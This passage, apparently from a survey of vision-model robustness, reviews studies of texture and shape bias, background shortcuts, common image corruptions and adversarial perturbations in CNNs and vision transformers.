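At equal levels of damage, all five CNNs lost more accuracy when the team blurred the photographs, which weakens texture, than when they distorted their shapes. This supports the view that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, but blurring also weakens contours. On one of the two shape measures Jiang and colleagues report, blurred photographs kept only 57% of the original value. The loss of fine contours may therefore explain part of the drop in accuracy.

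The 2018 paper's main observation has held up. When shape and texture conflict in these pictures, CNNs with standard ImageNet training mostly classify by texture, while people mostly classify by shape. Hermann and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found the same texture bias in the networks. The size of the bias is less certain, because the textures cover the background and people find many of them hard to identify. The bias is not a fixed property of convolution, since changes in training alone can reverse it in a ResNet-50.

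A high shape bias is weaker evidence that a network uses an object's overall form. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues built pairs of pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant, from the same 16 square patches in different arrangements. Training on stylized images greatly increased the shape bias of CNNs but did little or nothing to help them identify both pictures in a pair. *The Shape of Events* (2026) likewise reports that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet lost accuracy much as an ordinary one did when the experimenters shuffled the patches of a photograph. Such a network may have learned to use contours instead of texture while still making little use of how the parts fit together.

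## Rearranged image patches and the use of overall shape

In a picture of a cat, the contour of an ear or a paw is local shape, while the outline of the whole animal and the positions of its parts are global shape. Tests that set shape against texture do not separate local from global shape. Other experiments do, by scrambling photographs or by using pictures in which only the arrangement of the pieces distinguishes one animal from another.

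### Networks that ignore arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, took the extreme case and built networks that cannot use arrangement at all. Besides BagNet-33, they made versions with receptive fields of only 9 and 17 pixels. A BagNet computes a score for every class from each small patch of the photograph, and the logit of class *c* is the average over all *N* patches:

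$$z_c=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_c\cdot f(x_k)$$

$f(x_k)$ is the list of 2,048 features for patch *k*, and $w_c$ contains the weights for the class. Each position in the final maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 can depend on the whole photograph, whereas a BagNet scores each patch using only that patch. The order of the patches does not affect the sum. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

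A 33-by-33-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. With patches of that size, top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6%. With 17-pixel patches it was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. Doshi and colleagues report top-1 accuracies of 41.4% for 9-pixel patches, 55.1% for 17-pixel patches and 61.3% for 33-pixel patches, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Larger features and their arrangement may account for the 15-point gap between 33-pixel patches and ResNet-50, but most ImageNet photographs can be classified without them.

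Because each patch has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could find the patches that most influenced a classification. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers hold up their catch for the camera. In one photograph that both BagNet-33 and the ordinary CNN VGG-16 got wrong, a cleaver was labelled a "Granny Smith" apple, and the most influential patches showed the green edges of cucumber pieces.

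The success of BagNets leaves open whether ordinary CNNs work in the same way, so Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis program, which preserves the Gram matrices of a network's feature maps but moves the features around. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of these pictures very hard to recognise. The test somewhat favours VGG-16, because the program matches the statistics of features from the same kind of network. The method also does not work for ResNets.

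A second test does apply to them. Brendel and Bethge replaced square pieces of a photograph with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. If $\ell$ is the logit, *x* the photograph and $\delta_i$ the change to piece *i*, a BagNet satisfies

$$\ell(x)-\ell\Bigl(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Bigr)=\sum_i\bigl[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\bigr],$$

provided that the pieces lie further apart than the width of its receptive field. If hiding an eye lowers the logit by 2 and hiding a paw lowers it by 1, hiding both lowers it by exactly 3. In a network that combines distant parts, the joint loss can be larger or smaller than the sum. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks departed further from the equation. Adding up local evidence is therefore a fair description of VGG-16 and a rougher one of later CNNs.

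### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues, who criticised the cue-conflict test, measured how much accuracy people and networks keep when ordinary photographs lose one kind of information. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. They disturbed global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which are about 75 pixels wide and can still hold a whole head or wheel. They disturbed local shape in the same way with a 6 by 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts run through many such parts. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

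Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from a grid of written category names instead of the silhouette icons used in the earlier experiment, and could click "not clear" if they did not recognise anything. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
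|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost much of its accuracy only when the shuffled pieces became too small to hold whole parts of an object, which is why Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely on local shape. If the network depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have reduced its accuracy most, and the fine shuffle should have reduced it only a little, since each piece keeps its surface. The coarse shuffle should have been enough to ruin its accuracy if it depended mainly on the overall arrangement.

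A comparison with BagNet-33 helps explain the sudden drop. Of all the 33-by-33 windows in a 224-pixel photograph, about 44% lie wholly inside one piece of the 3 by 3 grid, but fewer than 3% lie inside one piece of the 6 by 6 grid. A network that ignored arrangement but used features of this size would therefore have almost no intact windows left to use after the finer shuffle. But the same cuts would also break up a 33-pixel stretch of fur or brickwork, so the result is better evidence about the size of the features than about whether they are contours or textures.

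### Problems with the local-shape explanation

The alterations did not remove equal amounts of shape and texture. By the team's own image measurements, a bilateral filter with almost the same settings removed 48% of the texture and 20% of the shape, while the 6 by 6 shuffle removed 82% of the shape. This supports Jiang and colleagues' objection that unequal damage may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Shuffling scored 100% for texture preserved, but the formulas cap the score at that value, so any fine detail that the cuts added would not raise it.

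Those cuts are a problem in themselves, because shuffling creates straight edges that do not belong to any object. To find out how much they matter, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled picture, two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled original. They did this for grids of 2, 4 and 8 pieces a side. With the 8 by 8 grid, accuracy was as follows:

| Network | Seams only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
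| ResNet-50, standard training | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91% | 35% |

The seams alone greatly reduced the accuracy of both ResNets, though some of that effect may come from the seams interrupting real contours as well as adding edges. Shuffling did much more damage to the standard ResNet-50. ConvNeXtV2 provides the clearest evidence that moving the pieces matters, because it performed well with the seams alone but lost most of its accuracy when the pieces were shuffled.

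The choice of photographs probably made the networks look more robust. Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so they may contain more evidence than the network needs. When the team tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, rather than 80%, and 24% after the 6 by 6 shuffle. The finer categories must explain some of this, as surface detail matters more for telling two breeds of dog apart than for telling a dog from a boat. Shuffling still did more harm than smoothing in 88% of the classes. Zebras, stone walls and guacamole were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

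The scoring was also stricter for networks than for people. A network's answer counted only if its category received more than 50% of the probability. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring category instead, the standard ResNet-50's result for the 6 by 6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, about the same as people's. There is therefore little or no gap between people and recent CNNs on this test.

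These problems mean that the experiment cannot give a reliable ratio of shape use to texture use, but they don't make the original texture explanation right. It is still fairly clear that an ordinary ResNet-50 needs intact pieces of a certain size and can classify images even when those pieces are in the wrong places.

### Why newer training helps with shuffled pictures

The modern ResNet-50 has the same design as the standard one but kept 62% of its accuracy in the 6 by 6 shuffle instead of 28%, so convolution did not cause the original weakness. The modern version was trained for 600 passes through the data instead of 100, with photographs that were altered far more. One alteration, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes their labels to match. Another, random erasing, blanks out a rectangle. Both train the network on images with straight cuts and missing parts,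 which shuffling also produces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may have influenced their results.

Their list of training settings suggests that the influence could be large. The eight networks trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy in the 6 by 6 shuffle, while the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. EfficientNet, one of those four, kept 24% even though it was trained on 300 million additional images. This is only a correlation among networks that differ in many other ways, and the team had to piece the settings together from scattered documentation. Still, a large influence would explain why some recent CNNs did no better than the standard ResNet-50.

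A high score on shuffled pictures is also ambiguous. A network that ignored arrangement would keep nearly all its accuracy if its features were small enough to fit inside the patches. But people kept 76%, and they certainly can use arrangement. The shuffle test measures how well an observer can name an object from fragments. To find out whether a network uses arrangement, experimenters need pictures that the network can classify only by using it.

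### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues made such pictures with visual anagrams, a method by Geng and colleagues for generating one image that becomes another when its parts are rearranged. To make an anagram of a wolf and an elephant, an image generator similar to the one behind the duck-rabbit mixtures predicts the noise twice at every step. It makes the first prediction for the current picture, guided by the word "wolf", and the second for the same picture with its 16 square patches rearranged, guided by "elephant". It then returns the second prediction to the original order, combines it with the first and uses the result to remove noise from the picture. The prompts also specify black paint on a grey background, so colour provides few clues about what is shown.

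The test has 72 pairs made from nine animals, among them bears, frogs, lizards and turtles. Its measure, the Configural Shape Score, is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

$$\mathrm{CSS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\bigl[\hat y_i^{(1)}=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ \hat y_i^{(2)}=y_i^{(2)}\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *y* is the correct animal, $\hat y$ is the network's answer, and the bracket is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would get both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or 1.2%. A network that relies only on what is inside the patches would give the same answer to both pictures, so it could classify half of the pictures correctly and still score zero. A network also can't raise its score just by becoming worse at textures, as it can with shape bias.

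| Network | Training | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (a ViT) | Photographs without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (a ViT) | Images with captions | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 identified both animals in only 12 of the 72 pairs, but this is well above chance, so it makes some use of arrangement. The highest-scoring networks were all vision transformers trained with captions or without labels. None of the CNNs tested, including ConvNeXt, was among them. The best networks approached the human score. Doshi and colleagues showed people each picture for 750 milliseconds, covered it with noise, and then asked them to choose one of nine icons.

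With 72 pairs, each pair accounts for 1.4 percentage points of a network's score, so small differences between scores mean little. The team later generated 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 networks again. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on a few particular pictures.

The black-paint style is unlike most photographs and could have put networks trained on ImageNet at a disadvantage. Doshi and colleagues reply that even networks with poor scores could classify single anagram pictures. This answers the objection only in part, because the style could still cause more errors on single pictures, and the score magnifies those errors by requiring correct answers for both pictures in a pair. A network that classified 70% of the pictures correctly, with errors independent within each pair, would score only 49%.

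Rearranging the patches also changes which ones touch, so a network might identify the animal from a small feature that crosses a seam, without using overall shape. The BagNets can detect such features, because a 33-pixel window can straddle the boundary between two patches, but they scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. Small features at the seams are therefore not enough. The control does not rule out that a network could succeed using features that span two or three neighbouring patches, without ever using the entire outline.

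### Shape bias without global shape

Like stylised training, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer raised shape bias with little effect on the Configural Shape Score. Across the 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues also found that removing the conflicting texture from the background of cue-conflict images increased the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylised training did, so shape bias can appear to improve when only the test images change.

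The networks' internal responses support the idea that ResNet-50 still relies on individual patches. Doshi and colleagues measured how similarly each network responded to two pictures of different animals built from the same patches, and to two pictures of the same animal built from different patches. Through to the last layer, ResNet-50 responded more similarly to the pictures that shared patches. EVA-CLIP did the same in its early layers, but the animal began to affect its responses after the middle layers, and by the end shared patches made no difference.

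One experiment restricted attention in a single layer of DINOv2 so that each small image patch could exchange information only with patches at most one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this made the score collapse. Blocking only the nearby patches had little effect. A supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches, although its design gives it the same access to them.

### The contributions of training and architecture

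The comparison of ViT-B/16 with SigLIP is the best evidence that training affects whether a network uses overall shape. Both use a vision transformer of the same size and patch width, and their ImageNet accuracy is similar, at 76.4% and 75.0%, but ViT-B/16 scored 23.6% on the anagrams and SigLIP scored 77.8%. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses overall shape, as the BagNets had already suggested. The comparison does not show which part of SigLIP's training made the difference, because SigLIP was trained on different images and with captions instead of class labels.

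Doshi and colleagues suspect that the training objective affects how much a network uses overall shape. DINOv2 trains one network on small crops of a photograph to match the output of another that receives larger crops, so it has to relate a part to the whole. Training on captions may have a similar effect if they describe the entire scene. Supervised ImageNet training also uses crops, but it only requires the correct label, which a network can often determine from local detail. This explanation is plausible, but the team compared existing networks and did not vary the objective while keeping the data fixed.

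The subject matter of the training images also affects which cues a network uses. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on satellite images, the networks depended more on texture and less on local shape than those trained on everyday photographs. With medical images, removing the colour substantially reduced performance on most of the datasets. The same convolutional design can thus come to rely on different cues, depending on which ones predict the labels.

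Architecture also has some effect, however. A ViT needs information about where its patches belong, and the standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position. Versions that encode the relative positions of patches scored between 38.9% and 52.8% on the anagrams, compared with 23.6% for the standard version. If the versions were otherwise trained alike, this design change more than doubled the score in the best cases.

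BagNets cannot relate distant parts of an image, however they are trained, but an ordinary ResNet-50 does not have this limit. Its low score more likely reflects training in which local features are usually enough. It is still unclear how far a CNN's score could rise with better training, because the DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP networks in the comparison were all transformers.

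## Unfamiliar backgrounds, noise and blur

BagNet-33 used an angler's fingers as evidence for a tench, because the two often appear together in ImageNet. A network can come to depend on an object's background in the same way, and then fail on an ordinary photograph of that object somewhere else. Noise and blur also cause errors on pictures that people recognise easily.

### Cows on beaches and animals at new camera sites

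*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, gave to three photographs of cows. Clarifai labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The labels shown for the third photograph, also taken by the sea, included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and "cow" may have been the sixth label.

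For a controlled test, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which take a picture when heat or motion triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. The dataset has 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as "coyote" and "bobcat". They took Inception-v3, a CNN already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on pictures taken on even days at ten of the sites. They then tested it on pictures taken on odd days at the same sites and on pictures from nine other sites. Its error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones.

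The background may not be the only cause. When the team cropped the pictures to the animals, the error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice as high. The crops contain some background, but the new sites also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. The mix of species was similar at both groups of sites, so it probably does not explain the difference.

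### How a background becomes a shortcut

*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) describes a set of generated pictures that makes the problem easy to calculate. In the training pictures, 90% of companion dogs are on snow and 10% in a jungle, while for working dogs the proportions are reversed. Suppose that a network ignores the dog and gives 90% to whichever type is more common on the background. Its average cross-entropy loss is

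$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1\approx 0.33,$$

less than half the 0.69 that it would get by always answering 50/50. If the proportions are swapped at test time, its accuracy falls from 90% to 10% and its loss rises to 2.08.

Even a network that recognises dogs well can lower its training loss by using the background. If the dog's appearance *d* and the background *b* are independent within each type, the odds of "companion" against "working" are

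$$\frac{P(\text{companion}\mid d,b)}{P(\text{working}\mid d,b)}=\frac{P(\text{companion}\mid d)}{P(\text{working}\mid d)}\times\frac{P(b\mid\text{companion})}{P(b\mid\text{working})}.$$

Snow multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If a dog's appearance alone gives a 20% chance of "companion" (odds of 1 to 4), snow raises the chance to 69% (odds of 9 to 4). This is the best possible answer for the training pictures and becomes a mistake only when dogs appear on other backgrounds. Researchers call a cue like snow a shortcut because it predicts the label in training but stops working when circumstances change.

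### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet objects

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured how much ImageNet classifiers depend on backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. The new background came from a photograph of the same class in one version and of a random class in another. Both versions contain traces of the cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects what the background reveals about the class.

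For five networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds. The least accurate network fell from 69.7% to 56.1%. Networks trained only on the nine classes lost 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why ImageNet training made networks less dependent on backgrounds, since neither the finer classes nor the larger number of photographs accounted for much of the difference.

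Backgrounds also contain enough information to classify many photographs without the object. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of photographs correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found at least one background that made a network return the background's class. They searched for the worst background for each object, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a typical background misleads a network.

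Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs. This loss would be expected from the odds formula, because the background is useful evidence in ordinary photographs. An engineer has to decide whether objects will still appear with the same backgrounds when the network is in use.

### Backgrounds and newer networks

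Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 networks, including CNNs, vision transformers and vision-language models, on backgrounds that were more or less closely related to the object. To measure how far apart two classes are, they used the weights $u_i$ with which a classifier's last layer computes the logit of class *i*:

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

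Classes with similar weights, such as two kinds of bird, are a small distance apart. The team put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. They also made 953,862 pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds from which the original object had been removed.

Every network became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant backgrounds, with an average drop of 14.5. The average drop was still 9.9 points after Bersch and colleagues allowed for the size and position of the objects and the difficulty of individual objects and backgrounds. CLIP followed the same trend, so training on captions did not remove it. But distances based on WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's classes, gave a different curve, and accuracy rose with distance for some backgrounds, more often those of human environments than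 of nature.

In some of ViT-B/16's errors, many of the network's patches favoured the correct object, but the final answer, which combines information from all patches, was a different class. Re-ranking the answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, but the team measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the method.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example of CLIP's dependence on backgrounds. When pictures had a railway track in the background, CLIP most often answered "locomotive", "bullet train" or "freight car". The paper suggests that trains and tracks appeared together in CLIP's training data.

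Xiao and colleagues infer that networks depend on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs. This is plausible, but people use context too, especially when an object is blurred. None of the studies above tested people on the changed backgrounds, so it is not known how large the gap is or whether newer networks have narrowed it.

### Noise, blur and ImageNet-C

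Noise and blur alter the object as well as the background. The edge filter from the first section gave 0 for a uniform dark area and 570 for an edge between brightness 10 and 200. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 50 to every pixel gives the filter's output a standard deviation of $50\sqrt6\approx122$, because six of its weights are 1 or −1. The filter then responds to many edges that are not there. Blur weakens its response to real edges. Spreading the change from 10 to 200 over five equal steps reduces the output from 570 to 228. In both cases, later layers receive feature maps unlike those from clear training photographs.

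Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C to measure such failures. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- Digital changes: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

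Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. A program produces them without using the network being tested, unlike adversarial perturbations, which are computed to cause errors. The rules discourage training on the same corruptions.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

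$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

ResNet-50's corruption error for Gaussian noise is 80%, meaning it made 80 errors for every 100 that AlexNet made. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions.

A network can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on clear photographs. A second measure, the relative mCE, therefore counts only the errors that corruption adds. It subtracts the network's and AlexNet's error rates on clear photographs from their respective $E_{s,c}$ values before dividing.

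| Network | Error on clear photographs | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. Its mCE was lower because it was more accurate on clear photographs to begin with. DenseNet-121 and the ResNeXt networks, CNNs that combine more features within or across layers, did better than ResNet-50 on both measures. Robustness therefore varied among CNNs, even those trained only on clear ImageNet photographs.

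Hendrycks and Dietterich called these classifiers "decidedly subhuman", although they did not test people on ImageNet-C. They relied on earlier experiments, including one by Dodge and Karam in which people handled noise and blur better than CNNs, even after the CNNs had trained on noisy and blurred images. They also cited Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016), who found that training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other types.

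### Does shape bias protect against corruption?

Geirhos and colleagues proposed a more general remedy, which was to make networks rely more on shape. If noise and blur mainly damage texture, such networks should be less affected. Their evidence came from Stylized-ImageNet, whose repainted photographs had raised ResNet-50's shape bias. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training on both ordinary and repainted photographs also lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%. But repainting also exposes the network to a much greater variety of surfaces and colours, which could improve robustness on its own.

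In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the two explanations by training networks on edge maps, which show an object's contours in white on black. They used ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. One network trained only on ordinary photographs. The others trained first on one of the altered datasets, then on that dataset combined with ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on clear photographs. The table gives their answers to 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and their average accuracy on the 15 corruptions.

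| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the shape bias but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted photographs. Training on the blended pictures gave the best accuracy, with far fewer shape answers than training on edge maps. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised training works because it varies the appearance of the pictures, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Repainting photographs in the style of other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings.

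Mummadi and colleagues judge shape bias mainly by the number of shape answers, which ranks the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on repainted photographs. The usual ratio of shape to texture answers reverses that order, because the network trained on repainted photographs gave almost no texture answers. There is still a good case against shape bias as the cause of robustness, since training on edge maps raised both measures without improving it. This does not prove that shape never helps, because edge maps also lack colour and shading, and what a network learns from them may not transfer well to corrupted photographs.

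Another experiment suggests that ordinary training already produces some of the features a network needs to recognize blurred images. Mummadi and colleagues took the network trained on photographs and used blurred pictures to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift its feature maps, leaving its filters unchanged. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The filters could therefore already extract the information needed for this higher accuracy, but the network had not weighted it correctly. The adjustment used the same corruption as the test, so it is not a general remedy.

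### People and recent networks on new distortions

ImageNet-C is a less reliable test for networks trained on web images, because a good score may come from having trained on the same kinds of damage. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found noise, blur, weather effects and compression similar to ImageNet-C's in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. They designed six more unusual distortions, including "glitched" pictures with displaced strips and shifted colours, and "stickers", which cover a picture with small pieces of other photographs.

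Nineteen people and 58 vision models sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose an icon. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" row combines the highest scores for each distortion.

| Observer | Main source of training images | All six distortions | Glitched | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | ImageNet | 19.9% | 20.8% | 7.0% |
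| EfficientNet-B3 (CNN) | ImageNet | 33.2% | 40.2% | 12.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B (CNN) | LAION | 42.3% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Larger version of ImageNet | 47.1% | 62.0% | 17.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (CNN) | LAION | 54.8% | 71.8% | 20.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION | 57.3% | 69.8% | 24.6% |
| EVA-G (a ViT) | Merged image collections | 67.5% | 70.8% | 53.4% |
| Average person | | 47.0% | 71.0% | 29.1% |
| Best person | | 55.2% | 78.7% | 35.7% |

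On this test, the best networks have caught up with people in accuracy. ConvNeXt-XXL, a CNN, did better overall than the average person, though ResNet-50 was still 27 points behind. But networks' errors only partly matched people's. Agreement between them, measured by kappa, was at most about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. Stickers covered 66% to 92% of the object on average, depending on severity, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks often used the background that remained visible. Part of the best networks' advantage over people may therefore come from the same background cues that mislead networks when an object is somewhere unusual.

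Architecture explains little of the improvement among the largest networks. ConvNeXt-XXL and ViT-H/14 both trained on LAION and scored within 2.5 points of each other. ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-XXL differed by 12.5 points, which suggests that size matters. Web images are not essential, since ViT-B/16 scored higher than ConvNeXt-B after training on a larger version of ImageNet with strong augmentation. However, Li and colleagues compared existing networks, so they could not measure the separate effects of data, size and augmentation.

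Augmentation can also help for the less impressive reason that the altered training images resemble the test images. Li and colleagues cite 2021 research by Mintun and others, who found that this resemblance improved some methods' scores on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. EVA-G may have had a similar advantage with stickers, since networks in its family learn by filling in hidden parts of images.

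*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) warns that early claims about the robustness of transformers often compared large, heavily pre-trained ones with smaller CNNs. Differences in size also limit a comparison in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), even though it uses versions of CLIP trained on the same data. On corrupted driving scenes, the versions with a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 had a mean corruption error about 25% higher than the version with ViT-L/14, which is a much larger network.

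Small transformers without large-scale training remain fragile. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), DeiT-S, a small ViT trained on 100 ImageNet classes, fell from 63.5% accuracy under the mildest defocus blur to 25.9% under the strongest. Some of that loss may be unavoidable. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the strongest level of ImageNet-C because corruption that strong often hides the object.

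## A panda labelled as a gibbon by an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation, unlike the noise and blur in ImageNet-C, is a small change to an image that a program computes from a network to alter the network's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that such changes can be too small for people to notice. They altered photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, and AlexNet then gave the label "ostrich" to every altered example shown in the paper. Over 64 images, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values.

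For an image *x* with *n* pixel values and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that produces this label:

$$\text{minimise }\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l\ \text{ and }\ x+r\in[0,1]^n$$

Here *f* gives the network's output, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps every pixel value within the permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, but an approximate search succeeded for every image and network they studied.

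Random noise is far less effective. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, to handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The digits became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The digit classifiers in these experiments had no convolutional layers, and some had only a single layer of weighted sums. So the first paper on the subject contained good evidence that the weakness is not unique to CNNs.

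### The panda and the fast gradient sign method

The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, one of the CNNs from the texture experiments, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change that people cannot see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled the perturbation pattern on its own "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence.

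Goodfellow and colleagues computed the change in one step. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Here the weights stay fixed, and a program works out how the loss depends on each pixel value and moves the pixels to raise it. If *J* is the loss, θ the weights and *y* the correct label, the perturbation is

$$\eta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\bigr).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ contains the slope of the loss for every pixel value. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each slope, so every value goes up or down by the same amount ε.

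For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixel values. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that an 8-bit PNG file cannot store such a small change, so the altered panda had to be given to the network as more precise numbers. This makes it a poor model of a practical attack, though the network's error is still striking. Later tests usually allow changes of up to 4 or 8 of the 255 steps.

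The method also worked on whole test sets. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of altered CIFAR-10 images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

### How tiny changes add up

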